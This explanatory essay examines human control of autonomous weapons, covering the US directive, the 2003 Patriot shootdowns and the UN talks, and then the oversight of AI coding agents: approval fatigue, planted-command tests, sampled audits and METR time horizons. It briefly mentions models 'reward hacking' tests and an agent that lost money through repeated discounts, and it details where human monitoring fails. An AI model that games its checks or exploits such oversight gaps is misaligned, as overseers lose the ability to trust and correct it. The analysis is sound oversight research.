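The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed to let a person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

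Under these definitions, a drone is semi-autonomous when it finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has confirmed, even if the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

Both versions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither defines "appropriate". The vagueness lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a long-range drone, but nobody can tell from the phrase alone whether a given weapon complies. The requirement covers commanders as well as operators, so the relevant judgment may be the decision to launch.

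### What happens when the link fails

The 2012 version required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a truck that had already been selected, but could not switch to another one. The Department of Defense kept this clause in a later amended version, then dropped it in 2023.

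The clause set a condition for avoiding a review by senior officials, who could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. It never banned weapons that choose targets while out of contact, so the change is smaller than it looks. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still normally needs senior approval.

The directive no longer requires engineers to show separately that a semi-autonomous weapon cannot pick a new target when it loses its communications link. They must still minimise failures, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. Testers could check the dropped requirement by cutting the link during trials, and it is hard to see what the department gained by removing it.

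An approved autonomous weapon may attack targets that no person selected, whether or not it is in contact with an operator. It must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. However, a weapon that is still within its time and area doesn't have to stop just because the link has failed. Geneva Call's guidelines for Ukrainian crews are stricter. They advise that an autonomous drone should switch to a safe mode when it loses its link.

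### What the senior review checks

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Before development, they examine the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they examine test results, training, the operator's controls and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

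The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and retest the weapon after changes. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews.

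The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires a standard of testing that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and calls for designers to reduce the risk of one to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. A single limit would hardly suit both an interceptor and a bomb, but without one, an outsider who knows that a weapon passed the review still knows little about how often it would attack the wrong target.

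Congress may add its own requirements. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them.

### When the operator has seconds

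Air-defence crews may run out of time to decide even with a perfect communications link. Suppose radar detects a missile 20 km away, approaching at 800 metres per second. It will arrive in 25 seconds, and the defenders must launch an interceptor well before then. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who looks at each one has at most 2.5 seconds per missile.

The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The 2012 exemption covered weapons defending crewed bases and vehicles, and excluded those that select people as targets. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended it to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and limited it to weapons that target equipment. That limit does not fully protect people, because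 equipment can include crewed aircraft.

There are good reasons to treat these weapons differently. Few civilian objects look like an incoming missile, and failing to fire may kill everyone on a ship. The exempt weapons also still need testing and legal review. But the exemption assumes that an operator can stop a mistaken engagement in time, and the directive doesn't specify the minimum time an operator must have or the share of mistaken engagements that operators must stop.

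### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire by itself or wait for its crew's order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer an electronic identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

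The inquiry blamed the failed equipment and classification rules broad enough to include the Tornado. It also found that the Patriot crew had trained mainly for generic threats rather than for spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

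In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's poor identification equipment, weak connections between batteries and largely automatic operation. Crews had learned to trust the software. Such trust might suit a massed missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one sortie in 10,000 had looked like a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, also blamed uncritical trust in automation and inadequate training.

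The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to hold fire, and waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check, so they had little basis for refusing its advice. A connection to headquarters might have helped them more than another 30 seconds to decide.

Supervision was closer to nominal in the F/A-18 case. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system showed a false missile track, and commanders ordered the launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire. The crew could have prevented this by choosing a mode that waited for approval, which would have been the better default with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles in the sky.

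### The dispute at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most states support. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

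All sides accept that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The sides disagree about whether states need further rules on what a person must do when software selects the targets.

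Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions at a preparatory meeting that September, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States asked for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Turkey, in another United Nations transcript, opposed using the experts' work as the basis for a binding agreement.

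Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a house that soldiers are using. The software would then have to recognise a kind of object without working out how people were using it.

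Russia's position would let each state decide whether a launch order is enough human control. A binding rule could set a common minimum, but it would achieve much less if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it. South Korea and South Africa warned against moving the talks to a separate forum, where major powers might not take part.

Before the Review Conference in November, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee proposed negotiating a draft protocol, to be ready by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the seven states had wanted one in 2027. The conference agreed to neither proposal. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate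 a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, had counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty.

On 21 November the delegates instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate an international instrument". States will not decide whether it will be binding until the experts have drafted it. The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which let the experts draft only elements of an instrument. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

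### Whether a person can exercise judgment in advance

The experts' report leaves room for a person to make the necessary judgment before the weapon starts searching. Italy said the report recognises human judgment and control "exercised directly or indirectly", and Turkey stressed that it does not require constant direct control. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

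Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can replace live supervision in simple conditions. If a commander knows that an area of open sea contains only enemy warships, and a weapon searches it for ten minutes and then shuts down, a live supervisor would add little. The limits are enough as long as the commander is right about what is in the area, the software recognises its targets and the weapon stays within them.

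The Tornado case shows that tight limits on target, place and duration are not enough if the system misidentifies an aircraft. The Patriot was defending a small area against a narrow class of target, and the whole engagement took about a minute, but two airmen died because their aircraft matched the description of the target.

Showing that software recognises its targets takes a lot of testing. Suppose a commander will accept at most one mistaken attack per 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles. Testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the software meets that limit. The result would hold only in conditions similar to those tested. If smoke raises the error rate to 5%, and a tenth of battlefield encounters happen in smoke, the overall rate is about one in 170, or about six times the accepted limit.

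Combat may not reveal the problem, because a one-way drone that is out of contact destroys its records when it hits something. Onboard recorders built to survive the explosion could preserve some of those records.

How well a time limit protects civilians depends on how often they enter the search area. If a civilian enters once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a ten-minute search is about 8%. If a nearby town starts to evacuate and someone comes through every ten minutes on average, the chance rises to 63%. The commander set the limit based on the earlier conditions, and without a link to the weapon nobody can correct it.

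An enemy can also defeat the limits. Decoys and disguises exploit the weapon's description of its target. A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its position correctly, and an enemy who jams the control link may also send false satellite-navigation signals. The weapon could then leave its permitted area while nobody can call it back. Testers should therefore attack the link and the navigation together. A weapon that can't reliably determine its position should stop attacking.

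Other changes affect whether an attack is lawful without changing how the target looks to the software. A ceasefire may begin, the crew of a tank may surrender, or friendly troops may capture the tank and drive it away. The duty to cancel an attack applies when a problem becomes apparent, and a commander who has lost contact might argue that no problem could become apparent, but accepting that argument would give armies a reason not to look. Where such changes are likely, the army needs either a communications link to the weapon or a person who chooses the target shortly before the attack.

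The 2025 draft also barred significant changes to the mission without a person's involvement. France told the September meeting that the final report contained no limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and wanted the experts to return to the issue. The omission is serious because a commander who approves a ten-minute search of one valley has made no judgment about the next valley, and a weapon that can extend its own search can attack people there whom nobody considered.

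## Coding agents: what happens when people approve every action

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Its supervisor has an advantage over a missile-defence crew because the agent can stop and wait for an answer. If human oversight of each action works anywhere, it should work here. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval of each action by default.

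### How an agent asks permission

A developer describes a task, such as fixing a program that crashes. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands to test the fix. Before taking an action that its settings do not already allow, it pauses and asks for approval, typically showing the command or naming the file. The developer can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Developers can also turn off the requests altogether.

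Checking the finished code is no substitute for these approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code.

Approval requests add up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 40 actions, though not all of them need approval. A developer interviewed for Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

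### One dangerous command among the routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether people notice when one of these requests is dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

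The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands both blocked, only the testers blocked, only the automated check blocked, and neither blocked.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
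| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the check, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Fatigue also cannot be the whole explanation, since people missed about 83% even early in a session.

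The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own code and a destructive command in an artificial environment would not have harmed them. Developers protecting a real database might do much better. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether a few testers would reliably catch such commands or all of them would sometimes catch one by chance.

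Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result when it announced that the automated check would become the default for most subscribers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on that announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions does not make them safe. But Willison noted that the check still missed 11% and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. The reviewers' poor performance does not show that doing better than an inattentive reviewer is a high enough standard.

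An independent experiment outside coding had a very different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. Automated review blocked about 54%, so it does not always do better than a person.

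The two catch rates are not directly comparable, because some participants may have knowingly allowed an extra action they liked. But the conditions favoured the participants. They judged only 18 requests, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, and they had all practised on examples first. A developer at work faces far more requests, nearly all of them harmless.

### What developers do on their own projects

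Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

The high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of requests. The sessions without approval requests are stronger evidence that oversight is missing, since a person who never sees a command cannot judge it. But if the 13.6% catch rate held in real use, those users would be giving up a safeguard that stops only about one dangerous command in seven.

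Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 of the 203 respondents carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The respondents who reviewed code carefully were evidently not much more careful than the others about commands.

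Developers who knew about the dangers did not review actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported laxer approval than other respondents for six of the seven types of action.

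Developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to secrets or personal data without checking first. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people like diffs. All these answers are self-reports from volunteers.

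Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People may overestimate how carefully they read. They may also read a command carefully and still not understand what it would do. One interviewee approved an action that did something different from what they expected.

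### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions, so they are evidently willing to say no.

Asking developers to approve a plan is better than asking them to approve each command. They review the plan once, before the agent has done much work, and they already have an opinion on what it covers. Commands come up in the middle of the job, often in a technical form, and refusing one delays work the developer wants done. In the June analysis, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When asked to approve a command, they have to judge the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

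The 39% rejection figure is good evidence that people read plans, but weaker evidence that they find the dangers in them. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, or just to ask for a revision, so the figure does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. When people supervised through plans, the agent took problematic actions less often, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that appeared. In the residual-risk model, reviewing a plan seems to lower the error rate *f* more than it raises the catch rate *c*.

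A sound plan can also contain a disastrous step. A developer may rightly approve a plan to "clear out the old test data" with no way to know that the agent will later run the deletion on the customer database. Approving plans therefore works best alongside some protection against harmful individual commands, though a person need not read every one.

### Whether experienced users abandon oversight or move it

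Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

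Anthropic concluded that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight. They approve fewer actions and monitor the agent more, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder, a news site, reported that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are accurate, because experienced users interrupted the agent at nearly double the rate but still let more than 90% of turns run without an interruption.

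Of the five reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five was to stop something dangerous. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, compared with 65% who stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

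An agent that needs approval for each action waits until the developer responds. A developer who relies on interrupting the agent instead also has to act before the action finishes. Someone who is watching can stop an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a command that deletes a directory may finish in under a second, before anyone has read it.

Oversight can move to other stages of the work too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers who set limits before handing over a task, plan it with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review the result. Of these, only limits set beforehand can reliably stop a fast, irreversible mistake. If people were moving their oversight to that stage, those who gave their agents more autonomy should also have used more safeguards. Wu and colleagues looked for this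 pattern but found that greater autonomy went with less scrutiny of actions and no more use of safeguards.

The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's reading for errors in the direction of the work. Developers still steer it and probably catch many of these errors. But many developers no longer approve each command before it runs, and they have no other safeguard against a single command that causes sudden damage.

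### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve actions get little practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives or doing the underlying task.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI models often use people's approval as a sign of success when training the next version. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently. Training on those approvals would favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's judgement even worse. This could happen without any developer intending it. They present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened in any product.

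Most of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy. Anthropic's testers showed a decline within a single session, which is too short for anyone to forget how to program. Boredom is a better explanation, and it should pass after a rest. To study lost skills, researchers would have to test the same developers over months, preferably on code they had to check without an agent's help.

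One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, whereas people using an agent are asked to authorise actions. The usage figures show that people do adapt, but the most common adaptation seems to be approving actions automatically.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

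Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it all for review |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors show whether the reviewer still catches them |
| Training and practice | Developers regularly do the task without AI |
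| Workload | Employers enforce breaks and rotate reviewers |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from saying yes |

Their paper makes an argument and does not itself test any of these ideas. At least two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals, including one to track whether an agent's writing style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Researchers have begun to look for better moments to ask for approval. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that confirming an agent's work at selected intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. Both results make the method attractive, but neither measures how many errors people catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) focused on how people locate errors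 in an agent's work, which is closer to the ability that matters here.

Asking people for approval less often does not help by itself. In one arm of her experiment, Yan let people write rules in advance that told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but people blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% when every action needed approval. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133 when the agent asked.

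Breaks and rotation would probably help a little. But even if a break restored people completely, Anthropic's testers would have gone back to catching only about 17% of dangerous commands. Warnings look even less promising, because awareness of the risks made little difference in Wu and colleagues' survey.

Planting errors is the best-supported way to measure the problem, because Anthropic's study was in effect a planted-error test with one error per person. An employer could run the same test on its own reviewers and give those who miss the error a rest or more training. Bainbridge warned that staged failures make operators distrust a system. Some extra distrust of coding agents might be welcome, but developers who come to expect drills may also mistake a real danger for one.

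### Whether approval became impossible or was badly designed

Checking 40 actions for 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes. A developer could do that while the agent waits, so approving every action in an ordinary session is feasible in the sense nuclear regulators use. But it is not reliable, and it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Checking 300 requests a day with the same care would take two and a half hours, and oversight is harder still when tasks are too long for anyone to follow.

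Much of the unreliability comes from how agents ask for approval. They ask about trivial and disastrous actions in much the same way, and often show the text of a command without explaining what it would do. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding agents, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both companies gain if their agents stop less often, but evidence from independent researchers mostly supports their view.

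It can still make sense for people to approve some actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This is a rough estimate that Anthropic's own model made from limited context. If it is about right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would stop about eight times in every 1,000 actions, and a person could spend several minutes on each request. But something would have to sort the actions first, and any irreversible action it misclassified as reversible would run without a human check.

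Yan's result casts doubt on whether a shorter list would be enough. People may approve eight requests as casually as 80 if each still looks like an obstacle to finishing their work. A fair test would repeat Anthropic's study with developers working on projects they care about. Half would see every request, and half would see only the irreversible actions, each with a plain statement of what it would destroy or disclose. If the second group still missed most of the dangerous commands, the case that people cannot review agents' actions reliably would be much stronger.

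## AI agents that work for hours or in large teams

A person could read every request from a coding agent that takes 40 actions. But some agents now do work that would take a skilled person days, and people often run several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as normal practice among its researchers, who still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A researcher running several agents can hardly follow every step behind those results.

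### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

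METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

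In early 2025, leading models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and Wijk and colleagues found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time.

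METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement.

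Time horizons for real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an extrapolation that gave the best model of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on the benchmark and in real work, the gaps narrowed to 33 and 41 times. Part of the difference is probably because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, since METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

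Agents can do much more if lower reliability is acceptable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But somebody still has to check what these agents produce because, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

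### Why longer tasks are harder to check

Suppose an agent analysing a medical survey records missing answers as "no" in its tenth action. The next 500 actions may contain no new errors but still use the false count, and a reviewer who reads only the last hundred will find nothing wrong. Longer tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If one action in 1,000 introduces an error that the agent never corrects, the chance of at least one such error is 4% in a task of 40 actions and 63% in a task of 1,000.

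Sometimes an agent's actions each look reasonable but together cause a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and the business lost money. A manager who approved each sale might well have allowed any one of those discounts. Checking the accounts weekly would have been less work and more likely to reveal the problem.

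Reviewers also lack context. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. A person who arrives in the ninth hour doesn't know that history. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to build a picture of the process, but a reviewer of nine hours of work would need much longer. The agent could write a summary, but the reviewer would then be relying on the agent for the information needed to check its work.

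The work may exceed the reviewer's skill too. This matters less if a program can test the result, because a person can then accept an answer without being able to produce it. But people still need to check automatic tests. METR looks for "reward hacks", in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, and has people examine the suspicious runs. If there is no automatic test, an expert has to judge the work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's employees judged the designs and did not rate any as clearly useful. A company that uses agents because it has no experts of its own would have no employee who could make that judgment.

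### How long it would take to review 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 19,950 agent-hours, and found a new enzyme system. If each agent took one action a minute, together they took about 1.2 million actions. If a person needed ten seconds to review each action, reviewing them all would take about 3,325 hours. The action rate and review time are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic.

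At ten seconds per action, one person working eight hours a day would need 416 days to review every action. Keeping up with the agents would take 158 people reviewing continuously for the 21 hours. A large organisation could arrange this, so reviewing every action would be physically possible but extremely expensive. If each action took a minute to review, the organisation would need as many reviewers as agents.

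Most of that effort would be wasted if, as seems likely, nearly all the actions were harmless searches. The project also differs from a long debugging job, where each step depends on the ones before it and a reviewer who looks at a few isolated steps learns little. A reviewer can check one part of a divided search without understanding the others. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and treats a search through a huge text the same way.

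### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities for AI safety in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on agents, they write that as chains of actions grow longer, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or get help from AI.

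"Impossible" is a reasonable judgement about what organisations will pay for and how carefully people read their thousandth request. Bengio and colleagues cite companies that report users approving requests without scrutiny, which fits the results of Anthropic's test with planted commands. But the word is too strong if it means that nobody could do it, as the 950 agents show.

Several companies already decide in advance when a human should step in. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Singapore's governance framework calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

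Bengio and colleagues also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. This is the opposite of a forced jump, and it assumes that partial oversight catches enough errors to keep people safe in the meantime and to show whether the agent should have more freedom. The companies' practices show that partial oversight can be built, but not how well it works, and Bengio and colleagues call for research on which practices work in real use.

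### Approving plans and irreversible steps

Approving a plan takes little time compared with a day of agent work, and people seem to read plans. But a plan is least informative for the kind of task that METR regards as typically long. If each fix reveals a new problem, nobody can know in the morning what the agent will need to do by the afternoon. The agent could ask for approval again whenever its plan changes substantially, much as the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons would have required a person to be involved in significant changes to a mission. But someone or something has to decide which changes are substantial, and if the agent decides, a mistaken agent may carry on without asking.

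Checkpoints before irreversible steps don't depend on predicting the whole task. Anthropic roughly estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At one action a minute, a single agent working for 21 hours would reach about ten such steps, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. A team of 950 agents would reach about 9,600, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 480 hours. A database search would probably involve far fewer irreversible steps than the average task, though.

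Waiting for approval delays agents more when they work overnight. An agent that reaches a checkpoint at six in the evening may stand idle until nine the next morning, so the company has a reason to classify more actions as routine. Checkpoints that review one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many small steps. An agent might place 500 small orders, each easy to cancel, and commit its company to a total that no manager would have approved. A limit on total spending would catch this.

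### Sampled audits

If reviewers read a random 1% of actions, they have a 99% chance of missing any particular bad action. In general, if they review a share *s* and there are *k* bad actions, the chance that none of the bad ones is in the sample is approximately

*(1 − s)^k*

The table applies this to the 1.2 million actions, still at ten seconds each. It assumes that bad actions are scattered at random and that reviewers recognise every bad action they see.

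| Share reviewed | Review time | Chance of missing a single bad action | Chance of missing all of 100 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 hours | 99% | 37% |
| 5% | 166 hours | 95% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 333 hours | 90% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 1,663 hours | 50% | Almost zero |

Sampling therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for stopping rare disasters. If only one action is bad, reviewers would have to read 95% of the actions to have a 95% chance of finding it. If they find nothing wrong in 3,000 random actions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one action in 1,000 is bad, but 1.2 million actions could still include nearly 1,200 bad ones.

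Reviewers would understand more if they read the complete records of a few agents instead of isolated actions. But bad actions may cluster. If all 100 bad actions came from one agent and the reviewers read the records of ten agents out of 950, they would have about a 99% chance of missing them all. Agents that run on the same model may share a fault, though, and one that appears in every agent's work will turn up in almost any sample.

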